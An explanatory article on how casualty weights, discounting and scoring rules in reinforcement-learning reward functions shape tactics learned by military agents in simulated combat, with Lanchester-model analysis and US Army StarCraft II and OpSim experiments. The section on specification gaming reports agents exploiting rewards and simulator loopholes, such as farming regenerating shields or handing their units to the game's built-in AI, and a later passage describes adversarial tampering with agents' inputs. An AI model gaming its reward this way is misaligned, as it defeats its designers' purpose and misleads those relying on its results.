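# How casualty and risk weights shape military policies learned in simulated combat

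## How a reward function prices casualties and risk

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in a simulated world, receives points for what happens there, and over many repetitions shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more points. Armed forces, defence companies and universities use it in wargames and combat simulators to produce artificial commanders and pilots whose tactics are learned, not written by hand. The designers still write the scoring formula, which has to put friendly losses on the same scale as ground taken and enemies destroyed. Given the formula and a few facts about how a simulated battle ends, anyone can work out how many friendly units a mission is worth under it, whether or not the designers thought of it that way.

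### How an agent learns from simulated battles

A simulated battle proceeds in steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The simulator then returns a new state and a number, the reward, which a *reward function* computes from what has just happened. The episode ends when one side wins or time runs out, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and in modern work it is usually a neural network. The training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all the ways an episode can turn out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes this goal for self-driving cars, and it applies to combat as well.

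In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (2023), a paper from Airbus and the German armed forces, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues trained an agent to command a battalion in ReLeGSim, a turn-based game in which each player leads up to ten companies. The agent receives a picture of the terrain and tables of friendly forces, enemy forces and available fire support. Each action is a short written order, built from a vocabulary of about twenty words and symbols such as "attack", "move" and "artillery". A training run took about a billion simulation steps, which one server could complete in a week. Early in training, the orders are close to random. After each batch of battles, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that orders that preceded a better return than usual become more likely. The procedure includes no military judgment except what people have built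 into the simulator, the list of permitted orders or the reward.

Most training also uses a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, which makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, so training maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its original value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 percent. Engineers use discounting largely because it makes learning more stable, but it also changes how much a casualty counts, as the arithmetic further down shows.

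### AI opponents and planning aids in late 2026

*Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that Marine Corps University would run an online tournament from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in which service members would play against an AI in scenarios involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The company Strategy Robot built the AI opponent, which uses "computational game-theory techniques" according to the US Marine Corps announcement. The announcement does not mention reinforcement learning, so the tournament is evidence of demand for such opponents but provides little information about how they are trained.

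The Air Force plans to use AI for both sides of its wargames, Blue (friendly) and Red (opposing). On 30 November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's Studies and Analysis division, said that the tools his staff use to explore courses of action for Blue "apply equally well on the 'red' side" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). A year earlier, the service had asked industry for systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" in a game.

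Planning aids are the other main use. The tool that Möbius and colleagues describe runs a scenario many times with different objectives or fire support and aggregates the results, so that an officer can compare tactics before a mission. A badly chosen casualty weight does direct harm here, because a planner may take the agent's behaviour as advice. The harm is less direct when the agent plays the opponent in training, where a Red force that wastes its units or never leaves its trenches gives people practice against behaviour they will not see from a real enemy.

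### The exchange rate

Published reward functions for combat are mostly weighted sums. *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, has the general form: a list of components (survival, missile hits, altitude, the final win or loss and several more), each multiplied by a weight that the user sets. Boiled down to two terms, such a function reads

reward = M × (1 if the mission succeeds, otherwise 0) − w × (friendly units lost).

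w is the *casualty weight*. Together, w and M set an *exchange rate*, the amount of mission progress or enemy loss that offsets one friendly loss. With M = 10 and w = 1, losing one unit offsets a tenth of the reward for success, so the highest-scoring policy will sacrifice a unit whenever doing so raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points.

A reward function that counts kills weighs one side's losses against the other's. The air-combat method in *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) gives the whole team a fixed bonus for each enemy aircraft destroyed and a fixed penalty for each of its own lost. Dividing the penalty by the bonus gives the number of kills needed to offset one lost aircraft. This ratio slightly understates the full penalty for a loss, because the function also rewards winning and penalises losing, and a team that has lost an aircraft is more likely to lose the fight. Knox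 and colleagues list this kind of overlap as a warning sign, since a designer who penalises one outcome through two terms easily loses track of the total.

Sometimes the exchange rate between friendly and enemy casualties depends on more than the formula's weights. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) presents a battle simulator whose reward at each step is the change in the friendly team's average health minus the change in the enemy team's average health. The two halves carry equal weight, but each average is taken over one team, so a unit's relative value depends on the sizes of the teams. If five friendly units face ten enemies, a friendly death lowers the reward by a fifth of a point and an enemy death raises it by a tenth, which makes each friendly unit worth two enemy units.

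How policies rank depends only on the ratios between the reward weights. Multiplying every reward by a thousand multiplies each policy's return by a thousand and leaves the ranking unchanged, though very large or very small numbers can make training less stable. Whether a penalty of 100 points per casualty is harsh therefore depends on how many points success earns. The cyber-defence simulator in *NetForge RL* (2026) has an unusually wide range of rewards. In its ransomware scenario, the defender gains 5 points for isolating a compromised machine and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. Ignoring a small penalty for acting, isolation gains points on average when the chance of compromise exceeds two in seven. In scenarios with industrial control equipment, the defender loses 10,000 points if a controller is physically destroyed, which outweighs nearly everything else. The paper warns that raw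 rewards from different scenarios are not comparable, because each scenario has its own scale.

A term that the designer leaves out of the reward function has a weight of zero. In a military example from Möbius and colleagues, units that earn reward only for eliminating enemies, and none for avoiding casualties or completing objectives, may put killing ahead of everything else.

Knox and colleagues offer a practical way to work out how a finished reward function trades risk against success. They compare an outcome the agent can have for certain, usually by doing nothing, with a gamble that can end well or badly. They then find the probability of success at which the function scores the two options equally. For a car, the certain outcome is staying parked, and the gamble is a trip that ends in either arrival or a crash halfway. They could do this calculation for nine published reward functions.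 Seven scored the crash above staying parked, and under all nine, driving as safely as a legally drunk American teenager scored at least as well as staying parked. Presumably no designer intended this. In combat simulations, too, a penalty that looks large can be tiny relative to the reward for reaching an objective.

### Three plans and one weight

An invented example shows what a single casualty weight can and cannot do. A commander has three plans. Holding in place never takes the objective and loses no units. A deliberate attack takes the objective half the time and loses two units. An assault takes it nine times in ten and loses three. Each plan's losses are the same whether it succeeds or fails. The reward is 10 for taking the objective, minus w for each unit lost.

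| Plan | Chance of success | Units lost | Expected reward | w = 1 | w = 2.9 | w = 3.1 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliberate attack | 0.5 | 2 | 5 − 2w | 3 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −5 |
| Assault | 0.9 | 3 | 9 − 3w | 6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −6 |

The assault beats holding when 9 − 3w is above zero, so it is the best option for w below 3. Above 3, holding is best. The deliberate attack is not the best option at any casualty weight, because it beats the assault only when w is above 4 and beats holding only when w is below 2.5.

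Behaviour therefore changes in jumps. Raising w from 1 to 2 has no effect, so a designer might conclude that the weight hardly matters, but raising it from 2.9 to 3.1 stops the attacks altogether. Close to the threshold, even a small error in the simulator can change whether an assault is worthwhile. At w = 2.9, it is worthwhile if its true chance of success is 0.9 but not if it is 0.85. Real simulators offer many more than three policies, so the steps are often smaller, and imperfect training blurs them. Even so, a small change in the weight can still change behaviour abruptly.

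A weighted sum of losses and success also can't select some sensible plans. The deliberate attack loses fewer units than the assault and is more likely to succeed than holding, so neither alternative beats it on both counts. It is the only attack available to a commander who can accept losing two units but not three. Researchers call a plan of this sort Pareto-optimal (no alternative improves one objective without worsening another), and they call the full set of such plans the Pareto front. On a plot with losses on the horizontal axis and chance of success on the vertical axis, a straight line from holding to the assault is at 0.6 where two units are lost. The deliberate attack lies below that line, at 0.5, so either holding or the assault always has a higher weighted sum, whatever the weight. The same limitation applies to any plan that sits in a dent in the front, and *Preference Conditioned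 Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "well-established".

Agents trained on a weighted sum of objectives can miss good trade-offs too. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) used a standard test problem in which a submarine looks for treasure, richer treasures lie farther away, and each step loses a point. The version they chose has ten best trade-offs, which form a front that is dented along its length. They trained agents with eleven settings of the weights, from all treasure to all speed, and found only the two extreme solutions. An algorithm that keeps the objectives separate found nine of the ten. This is a toy problem, and the result doesn't show how often military trade-offs have this shape, but it does show that trying more weights doesn't solve the problem when they do.

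One can defend the weighted sum for someone who faces the same decision hundreds of times and can pool the results, but the defense is weak for a commander with a single battle to fight. Suppose the commander rolls a die, holds on a one or a two, and assaults otherwise. Average losses are then two units, the same as for the deliberate attack, and the chance of success is 0.6 instead of 0.5. The deliberate attack is therefore inferior on average, and a method that judges by averages makes no mistake in ignoring it. But in a single battle, the commander who rolls the die has a two-in-three chance of losing three units, which is more than the force could bear.

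### Expected losses and risk

The dispute is therefore about whether average losses are the right measure. Standard reinforcement learning maximises an expected return, so a casualty term proportional to losses affects that return only through its average. The deliberate attack above always loses two units. A variant that loses none nine times in ten and twenty units one time in ten also loses two on average, so with equal chances of success both attacks score 5 − 2w for any w. If the force has twenty units, the variant has a one-in-ten chance of destroying it entirely, but the reward function adds no penalty for that risk beyond the average loss.

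Raising the casualty weight lowers both plans' scores by the same amount. The penalty can distinguish between them only if it depends on losses in some other way. If it grows with the square of the losses, the penalty is 4w for the steady plan and 40w for the erratic one. Designers can also cap losses or use tail-risk measures, which are calculated from only the worst fraction of outcomes. Military officers ordinarily use "risk to force" to cover the spread and the worst case as well as the average, so a casualty weight captures only part of its meaning.

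In a sense, even a plain weighted sum sets a tolerance for risk, because it fixes the chance of success at which trying for the objective becomes worthwhile. In the example, an attack that is sure to lose three units breaks even when its chance of success is 3w/10, so at w = 2 its expected reward is positive only above 60 percent. This sets a tolerance for mission failure at a given loss of units, but doesn't limit how widely the loss itself may vary.

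### Time penalties, discounting and the end of the episode

How readily an agent accepts casualties depends on the other terms in the reward function as well as the casualty weight. Suppose the designer of the three-plan game deducts 0.02 points per step to discourage delay. Holding lasts the full 100 steps and now scores −2, while the assault takes 20 steps and loses only 0.4 points to the deduction. The assault now scores higher than holding for any casualty weight w below about 3.5, up from 3. An agent with a weight of 3.2 would previously have held its position, but it will now attack and lose three units every time.

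Discounting can push the other way. In an attack, the losses tend to come early and the objective late. Suppose the assault takes its losses at the outset and reaches the objective 50 steps later, with γ = 0.99 and no time penalty. The 10 points for success then count for about 6, and the assault stops being worthwhile at w = 1.8. With γ = 0.999, the limit is about 2.85. A discount factor chosen to stabilize training can therefore greatly lower the casualty weight at which the agent stops attacking. In a battle where the gains come first and the losses later, such as a raid that leaves the raiders cut off, the same discount reduces the penalty for those losses. Knox and colleagues regard discounting as part of the solution method and leave it out when they compute which outcomes a reward function favors. That is reasonable for judging the designer's intentions, but discounted values are usually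 better for predicting what a trained agent will do.

When an episode ends also affects how much casualties and risk count, because nothing that would have happened afterwards changes the score. If a force takes the objective on the last step but would have lost it and been destroyed ten steps later, the attack still scores as a clean success. An agent whose state includes the clock can learn to attack at the last minute for this reason alone.

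How the reward function scores a time-out matters just as much. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, and they report that the penalty for losing often makes agents avoid combat. To counter this, they declare the friendly team the loser if time runs out with both sides equally healthy. If the winning side typically finishes with 40 percent of its health, a victory scores 1.4 in total and a defeat −1.4. If a stand-off scored 0, fighting would have a better expected score only when the chance of winning was above one in two. Scoring a stand-off at −1 lowers that threshold to one in seven.

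The strategy-game agent in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) works under the opposite rule. It gains 10 points for a win, loses 10 for a defeat and scores 0 if time runs out. If these were the only rewards, an agent that can stall should fight to a finish only if it is more likely than not to win. But other terms in the function encourage action. Each attack order against an enemy-held square earns 0.6 points even if it does no damage, so seventeen such orders earn more than a victory. The function has no term for friendly losses. The paper acknowledges that these intermediate rewards may not rank policies in the same order as their win rates.

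Rewards of that kind are examples of *reward shaping*, extra terms that designers add to speed up learning or steer behaviour. One technique, potential-based shaping, is proven to leave the best policy unchanged. Most shaping has no such guarantee, and even small terms can do harm. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) describes a squad of computer-controlled characters fighting an evasive opponent. A character earns 0.5 points for a damaging hit and loses 1 point when it dies. The shaping terms had coefficients of only 0.01 to 0.02, but the term for retreating could cancel the reward for staying close to the enemy, and in some episodes both sides backed away and never fought. The designers then halved the coefficients. Here too, the death penalty understates what a character loses by dying, because only survivors collect the 5 points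 for a win. When the squad has an 80 percent chance of winning, a character that dies gives up 4 expected points on top of the 1-point penalty, so its life is worth ten hits rather than the two implied by the penalty alone.

Papers often omit the facts an outsider would need to check any of this. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving papers and found that only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and step length. They got the missing details by writing to the authors.

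### Specification gaming and simulator loopholes

Researchers call it *specification gaming* when an agent scores highly on the reward as written but defeats its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including a typical case from 2024. A programmer training an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red gave it points for reaching screens sufficiently different from those it had already seen, to encourage it to explore. The agent left the first house, found a spot with animated water and flowers, and stayed there because the animation kept producing "new" screens. Raising the threshold for novelty solved the problem. Knox and colleagues object that the term "specification gaming" unfairly blames the agent, which has only optimised the flawed formula it received. Their objection is reasonable, and it applies with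 some force to combat agents that sacrifice units according to the casualty weights their designers set.

Two cases from the same collection, both from a research version of the combat game StarCraft II, show the difference between a fault in the reward and a fault in the simulator. In one, the designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their energy shields, which some units can regenerate. The agents learned to let these enemies recover their shields so they could shoot them down again. The simulator was working as intended, but the reward did not limit how many points the agents could earn from a single enemy. In the other case, the agents found that if they left the area in which the training software controlled them, the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought fairly well, which raised their scores. The reward was sound in this case, but the way the software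 was built gave the agents an unintended way to win.

A badly chosen casualty weight is a different problem from either of these. An agent that loses three units per assault at w = 1 has exploited nothing, because the losses are real within the simulation, the agent does take the objective, and the formula ranks the plans as its weights imply. The remedy is to change the weight or the form of the penalty, whereas the regenerating shields call for a change in what the reward measures. No weight would have stopped the runaway units, and a heavier casualty penalty might well have given the agents another reason to leave the field and let something else do the fighting. The designers changed the rules at the boundary instead. Dharna and colleagues remark that they would have classed this case as a faulty reward if the designers had chosen to penalise the handover, so the line between the two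 categories depends partly on where the designers make the repair.

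## Choosing a casualty criterion in the equations of attrition

When a trained agent loses units needlessly, the cause may be the reward function, the training or the simulator, and it can take a lot of work to tell which. Decades earlier, analysts studied the effect of casualty scoring without this ambiguity. They described battles with simple equations, solved them exactly and changed only the scoring, so any change in the best plan had to come from it.

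### Lanchester's equations

In 1914 the English engineer F. W. Lanchester set out to justify the military principle of concentration, which tells a commander to mass as much force as possible at the decisive point. His model has two forces, x friendly units and y enemy units, shooting at each other with aimed fire. Each enemy unit destroys friendly units at a rate a, and each friendly unit destroys enemy units at a rate b:

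dx/dt = −a·y  and  dy/dt = −b·x.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dx/dy = (a·y)/(b·x), the number of friendly units lost per enemy unit destroyed at any given moment. Rearranging and integrating shows that the quantity

b·x² − a·y²

keeps the same value throughout the battle. Numbers enter as squares, so analysts call this the square law. If both sides shoot equally well and 200 units fight 100 to the finish, the winner has √(200² − 100²), or about 173, left and has lost 27. Had the same side sent only 150, it would have lost 38. Extra units lower the winner's losses because they shorten the battle and improve the exchange at every moment of it.

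Not all fighting follows the square law. Under the linear law, which applies when a battle breaks up into separate duels, the ratio of losses doesn't depend on how many units each side brings. In *Methods of operations research*, Morse and Kimball (1951) report that fighter combat in the Pacific in 1943 and 1944 was closer to the linear law. American pilots shot down about ten Japanese fighters for each one they lost, roughly regardless of the size of the engagement.

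### Three ways to score the same victory

Taylor (1977), in *Optimal Commitment of Forces in Some Lanchester-Type Combat Models*, asked how many units a commander should send into a battle that he is going to win anyway. The enemy's force is fixed, the commander knows it, and he decides once, before the fighting starts. Taylor compared three criteria, each of which the commander wants to make as small as possible:

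- friendly losses;
- the loss ratio, which is friendly losses divided by enemy losses;
- the loss difference, which is friendly losses minus enemy losses.

Taylor took the second and third criteria from the analysts Pugh and Mayberry, who had called them "almost equivalent". He showed that whether they are nearly equivalent depends on what ends the battle.

Suppose first that the enemy gives up at a fixed strength, say when 50 of its 100 units are left. Every winning plan then destroys exactly 50 enemy units. The loss ratio is friendly losses divided by 50 and the loss difference is friendly losses minus 50, so ranking plans by either gives the same order as ranking them by friendly losses. With equal effectiveness, a force of 150 loses 27.5 units and a force of 200 loses 19.7, so sending 200 is better on all three measures. A weighted sum also leads to the same choice for any casualty weight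 above zero, so a designer who tested several such weights in this simulator would see no difference between them.

Now suppose the enemy withdraws when it is outnumbered by a certain ratio, a rule some defence analyses of the time used. A larger friendly force reaches that ratio sooner, so the enemy leaves with more of its units intact. The commander's choice then affects both sides' losses, and the three criteria can disagree.

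The linear law is the clearest case. Taylor considered an enemy force of 100 units that breaks when outnumbered 4 to 1, with the two sides losing units one for one. Sending 150 units results in 83 losses, sending 200 results in 67, and sending 300 results in 33. A commander who counts only his own losses should therefore send everyone he has. But the two sides' losses are equal however many units he sends, so the loss ratio is always 1 and the loss difference is always 0, and neither criterion favors one force size over another.

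### Sending 150 or 200

Under the square law, the criteria can lead to opposite choices. In the following example, which uses invented numbers rather than Taylor's, both sides are equally effective, and the enemy has 100 units and breaks when outnumbered 3 to 1.

| Units sent | Friendly losses | Enemy losses | Loss ratio | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 49.6 | 76.5 | 0.65 | −26.9 |
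| 141 | 35.6 | 64.9 | 0.55 | −29.3 |
| 150 | 31.4 | 60.5 | 0.52 | −29.1 |
| 200 | 16.3 | 38.8 | 0.42 | −22.5 |
| 250 | 7.0 | 19.0 | 0.37 | −12.0 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0 |

A force of 200 has lower losses and a better loss ratio than a force of 150. The force of 150 has the better loss difference, although it loses nearly twice as many units to win the same battle. If the commander can send any number, sending about 141 gives the best loss difference. Taylor's own table, for a breaking point of about 3.16 to 1, shows the same pattern, with the best loss difference at 144.

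The smaller force does well on the loss difference because it fights for longer. The side with 150 units starts by losing two units for every three it destroys, and by the time the enemy breaks it is losing one for every three. It destroys more units than it loses throughout, so continued fighting improves its score. Sending 200 units improves the exchange ratio further but ends the battle in less than half the time, with 61 enemy units alive instead of 40. Taylor proved that the loss difference favours sending everything if the victor is still losing at least one unit per enemy unit at the end, assuming that extra units improve the exchange ratio and the passage of time alone does not. Under those assumptions, the conflict can arise only if the victor is losing less than one unit per enemy unit by the end.

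A reward that gives one point for each enemy unit destroyed and deducts one for each friendly unit lost is the loss-difference criterion with its sign reversed. The US Army used an equal-points reward of this kind to train artificial commanders. In a battle like the one above, an agent that perfectly maximised this seemingly neutral reward would hold back units that could have reduced friendly losses, because a quick victory leaves too many enemy units intact. It would still hold them back if scored by each team's average health, as in the simulator of Lee and colleagues. With 150 units against 100, a friendly loss then counts for two thirds of an enemy one, and with 200 it counts for half, so sending 150 still scores better than sending 200.

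A casualty weight w above 1 can change the choice, because the commander now minimises w × (friendly losses) − (enemy losses). Sending 200 units instead of 150 saves 15.1 friendly units but also spares 21.7 enemy units, so the larger force is better once w exceeds 21.7/15.1, or about 1.44. If he can send any number up to 300, the best number rises smoothly with the weight, from 141 at w = 1 to 177 at w = 1.5 and 214 at w = 2. At w = 3 it reaches 300, and the enemy breaks before anyone fires. Fighting gains him nothing at that weight, because his best exchange is three enemy units for one of his own.

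This is nearly the reverse of the three-plan example, in which a higher casualty weight made the commander stay where he was because attacking always lost more units than holding. Here, victory is certain and there is no penalty for sending extra units, so a commander who cares more about casualties sends an overwhelming force. Predicting whether a high casualty weight will make an agent passive therefore requires knowing what options the simulator offers.

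Counting only his own losses makes a commander passive if he can't win. Taylor considered a friendly force that stops fighting once it falls to a fixed strength and can't defeat the enemy however many units the commander commits. Each additional unit he commits is one more lost, so he should commit as few as possible. That may be sensible, or it may abandon a position worth defending, but the criterion doesn't include the position's value.

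Whether 150 or 200 is better depends on the purpose of the battle. If the aim is to take a hill, the 61 enemy units that escape may not matter much, and 200 is clearly better. If the same units will return next week, destroying 22 more of them now may justify losing 15 friendly ones. A designer has to decide which of these battles the simulation represents before choosing the weight.

### What survivors are worth at the end

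The same problem arises when a commander can revise decisions from minute to minute. Taylor (1980), in *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare*, reviews a model of a battle in which a friendly force of one kind divides its fire between two kinds of enemy. The final score is r points for each friendly survivor, minus p points for each surviving enemy of the first kind and q for each of the second. Since the starting numbers are fixed, awarding r points for each friendly survivor ranks outcomes the same way as deducting r points for each friendly loss, so r is a casualty weight.

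The best plan concentrates all fire on one kind of target at a time. To choose which kind, the commander multiplies the rate at which one friendly shooter destroys each kind by the rate at which that kind destroys friendly units. The product measures how quickly a shooter removes the enemy's ability to kill. If p and q are proportional to how deadly the two kinds are, the commander should fire at the kind with the higher product until none is left. If the score overvalues the less dangerous kind, then in a battle of fixed length the best plan can switch to that kind before the battle ends.

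Equal points for every kill can do this. Suppose enemy machine-gun crews are four times as deadly as riflemen and half as easy to hit, which makes them twice as good a target. A friendly shooter destroys a rifleman every 50 minutes on average, and a rifleman destroys a friendly unit at the same rate. Each enemy destroyed earns one point, and each friendly loss subtracts one. Under Taylor's formula, the force fires at the machine guns until 20 minutes before the end and at the riflemen from then on, provided nobody runs out of units first. A machine-gun crew destroyed in the last few minutes had little time left to do harm, so destroying it earns little more than its one point, and riflemen are easier to hit.

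The casualty weight determines how long the period after the switch lasts. With no penalty for friendly losses, the switch comes 48 minutes before the end, and with a penalty of three points it comes 8 minutes before. Raising the weight shortens the period without eliminating it. The period disappears when a machine-gun crew is worth four points, in line with how deadly it is. Agents trained at the Naval Postgraduate School responded similarly to the end of the game, learning to attack on the last turn.

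In practice, a force can redirect its fire only gradually. Taylor found that the best plan under this constraint has the same structure but starts shifting fire earlier. Units would then turn away from the most dangerous targets while those targets could still do considerable harm.

### What the equations leave out

These results assume a very simple world in which the commander knows both sides' strength and the exact point at which the enemy will break, and the enemy doesn't respond to what he does. Some versions let both sides choose, but they are much harder to solve, and Taylor remarks that analysts have generally solved them only in part. The results also involve no learning. Solving the equations gives the best plan for each criterion, while a real training run may stop well short of it.

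The model also treats losses as certain. Sending 150 units always results in the loss of 31.4 of them, so the model can't represent the risk that an attack goes badly wrong. Taylor and Powers studied the fire-division problem with random casualties and found essentially the same best policy. But Hanna showed that the random and deterministic versions can give quite different answers when there are very few combatants. Many of the simulators in which agents train have only a handful of units on each side.

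Even the advice to bring more force has exceptions. Suppose both sides also have artillery that the other can't reach, and it destroys a fixed share of the opposing units each minute. Each unit added then gives the enemy's artillery another target. Sending more units makes the exchange worse if the product of the two artillery forces' destruction rates exceeds the product of a and b, the rates at which the units themselves destroy each other. Much of the analysis also depends on the rule for ending the battle, which is among the least certain parts of the model. Taylor doubted that force levels alone determine when real units stop fighting, and he called for more research.

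### Guns on merchant ships

The choice of criterion has also decided practical questions even where no equations were involved. Early in the Second World War, aircraft were badly damaging British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and some of the ships received anti-aircraft guns and crews. Guns were scarce and the crews had little training. According to Morse and Kimball, people argued for nearly a year about whether the programme was worth its cost. When analysts went through the records, they found the gunners had shot down the attacker in only about 4 percent of attacks.

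By that measure the guns were a waste, but their purpose was to protect the ships, so the analysts compared ships that had fired with ships that had not. Bombing was considerably less accurate against the ships that fired, and they were less than half as likely to be sunk, a benefit worth more than the guns cost. The comparison wasn't an experiment, and crews that fired may also have been more alert in other ways. Still, a reward based on aircraft shot down would have given a gunner nothing in 24 attacks out of 25, including those in which his fire saved the ship.

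A casualty weight that counts every friendly unit hit equally would miss differences in how serious the hits are. A British study of damage to cruisers found that bombs caused more than half of the cases in which a cruiser was damaged or sunk. The analysts then counted the months each ship was out of service, counting a sunk ship as 36 months, about the time needed to build a replacement. By that measure, a torpedo hit was about three times as serious as a bomb hit, and torpedoes were the larger problem.

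Morse and Kimball also describe an exchange rate that analysts derived from a campaign's purpose. In late 1942, British aircraft could escort convoys, bomb submarine bases or hunt submarines in the Bay of Biscay. To compare these uses, the analysts estimated how many Allied ships each would save. An average German submarine sank about 0.8 ships a month and lasted about ten months on patrol, so sinking a submarine saved about eight ships. A second estimate, based on the six months needed to train a new crew, gave about six ships.

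A hundred flights over the Bay sank half a submarine and delayed others, saving four or five ships in all. A hundred flights against the bases sank no submarines but slowed repairs enough to save one ship. A hundred flights protecting threatened convoys saved about thirty. A score that counted only submarines sunk would have given the base raids no value and credited the convoy flights only when they sank a submarine. The rate of six to eight ships per submarine held only for that stage of the war, because it depended on how long submarines survived and how many ships they found.

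## The US Army's artificial commanders in StarCraft II and OpSim

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory in which software learned to command a brigade-sized attack. The team built one version of the battle in the commercial strategy game StarCraft II and another in OpSim, a military planning simulator from Cole Engineering Services. In both versions, the rewards valued friendly and enemy units equally and also gave points for progress on the ground. How much a casualty counts depends heavily on how those points work.

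### Crossing the river bed

The scenario, called TigerClaw, comes from a course for Army captains. Blue, an armoured task force, has to cross a dry river bed, defeat the Red force defending the far side and take control of certain locations. The river bed has only two usable crossing points. The researchers rebuilt the terrain in the game's map editor and turned its science-fiction units into tanks, infantry, artillery and helicopters by changing their speed, weapon range, damage and health. They took speeds from the scenario's orders and ranges from public sources, but estimated damage and health, aiming for a fight that would challenge both sides. The number of units lost in a simulated attack therefore depends partly on a choice about game balance.

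They also replaced the game's scoring system. Blue gained 10 points for crossing the river bed and lost 10 for retreating over it. It gained 10 for destroying a Red unit and lost 10 when Red destroyed one of its own. Goecks and colleagues write of "the Blue Force crossing", which could mean a single award for the whole force. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) trained new agents on TigerClaw for *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* and specified 10 points for each unit that crosses. For a force of ten units, a single award would offset the loss of one unit, while an award per unit would offset the loss of all ten.

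With a payment per unit, the points for one Blue unit add up as follows. The last column leaves out the terrain reward.

| What the unit does | TigerClaw | Attrition reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out of range | 0 | 0 |
| Dies before crossing | −10 | −10 |
| Crosses, destroys nothing, dies | 0 | −10 |
| Crosses, destroys nothing, survives | 10 | 0 |
| Crosses, destroys one Red unit, dies | 10 | 0 |
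| Crosses, destroys one Red unit, survives | 20 | 10 |

A unit that crosses, destroys one enemy and dies earns as much as a unit that crosses safely and does nothing. One that dies on the far bank without destroying anything scores the same as one that never left its starting position. This assumes that a unit keeps its crossing points when it dies, since neither paper mentions deducting them. If ten units cross, destroy a total of five Red units and all die, Blue scores 50, compared with 0 for staying out of range.

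A unit that survives its crossing scores 10 points more than one that dies, and it can go on to destroy more of the enemy. Under these weights, a crossing with few losses is therefore better than one with heavy losses, though either is better than no crossing.

The penalty for retreating prevents one kind of specification gaming, because a unit that crosses back and forth gains and loses the same 10 points each time. But it also weakens the incentive to withdraw, because Blue loses 10 points whether a unit facing destruction on the far bank retreats or stays and dies. Saving the unit improves the score only if it can later cross again or destroy something, and near the end of an episode it may not have time for either.

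The trained agent fought 100 test battles against the game's built-in opponent, and one human player fought ten. The agent scored slightly higher than the human and lost fewer units. Ten battles by one player are a weak basis for comparison, and it isn't clear how well trained the agent was. Goecks and colleagues report training this agent for 8,000 battles, but they also write that their StarCraft agents needed more than 40 million steps for satisfactory results, or about 64,000 battles at their reported simulation rate.

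In later experiments on TigerClaw, Dabholkar and colleagues trained an agent for about 376,000 battles with A3C, the algorithm used for the 2021 agent. It scored significantly lower than an agent trained with another algorithm, PPO, for 134,000 battles. The 2021 agent may have been well short of the best policy for its reward, so its low casualties are weak evidence of what the weights favour.

### A defence without points for ground

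The second StarCraft map, NTC, reverses the roles. It represents the area around Fort Irwin, home of the Army's National Training Center. Blue starts by defending the fort, and Red advances from nearby Bicycle Lake to destroy it. Dabholkar and colleagues kept the attrition reward but dropped the terrain reward, to encourage Blue to defend and to concentrate on maximising Red losses. The remaining formula is ten times the difference between Red and Blue units destroyed, the loss-difference criterion that Taylor analysed.

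Instead of defending, the agent usually pursued the Red units aggressively and eliminated them. The reward may explain this, since it gives 10 points for destroying a Red unit anywhere on the map and none for holding Fort Irwin. The designers wanted both defence and maximum Red losses, which can require different behaviour, but they rewarded only Red losses. To get a defence, they could have added points for every step in which no Red unit was inside the fort.

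It is impossible to say how much the missing terrain reward contributed, because the terrain, Blue's task and Red's behaviour also changed. Red followed a script in both scenarios, but it defended in TigerClaw and attacked in NTC. A cleaner test would train two agents on the same map, one with the terrain reward and one without.

Dabholkar and colleagues mainly studied what happens when an enemy tampers with the agent's information. They added small distortions to the map image and unit data given to trained agents, calculated to push the agents towards worse orders. In TigerClaw the PPO agent then sent its units to empty parts of the map, and Blue losses rose. Its aviation units, which were critical to winning, ended with 2 percent of their health on average.

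In NTC, the same kind of tampering made Blue drift away from the advancing enemy. Blue losses rose only slightly, but far more of Red survived. Someone tracking only friendly casualties would hardly have noticed that the agent was no longer performing its task.

### The price of delay in OpSim

OpSim connects to the Army's command software and ranks friendly plans by casualties, equipment loss, fuel, ammunition and other criteria. For training, Goecks and colleagues gave it a separate reward with five terms:

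- −0.5 for a friendly unit damaged
- −1.0 for a friendly unit destroyed
- +0.5 for an enemy unit damaged
- +1.0 for an enemy unit destroyed
- −0.01 for each kilometre from the goal, at every step.

Losing a friendly unit and destroying an enemy unit again carry equal weight. The distance penalty is small per step compared with the other terms, but it accumulates. A unit 10 kilometres from its goal loses 0.1 points per step, so waiting there for ten steps lowers the score as much as losing a unit.

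Park, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Peering Through the Fog of War*, trained later agents on the same scenario in OpSim. Their 950,000 battles took 285 million steps, an average of 300 each. If the 2021 battles were equally long, a unit that waited 10 kilometres from its goal throughout would lose 30 points, while one that advanced steadily and arrived after 50 steps would lose about 2.5. The difference would offset the destruction of 27 friendly units, more than twice the 13 that each side had in the 2022 version.

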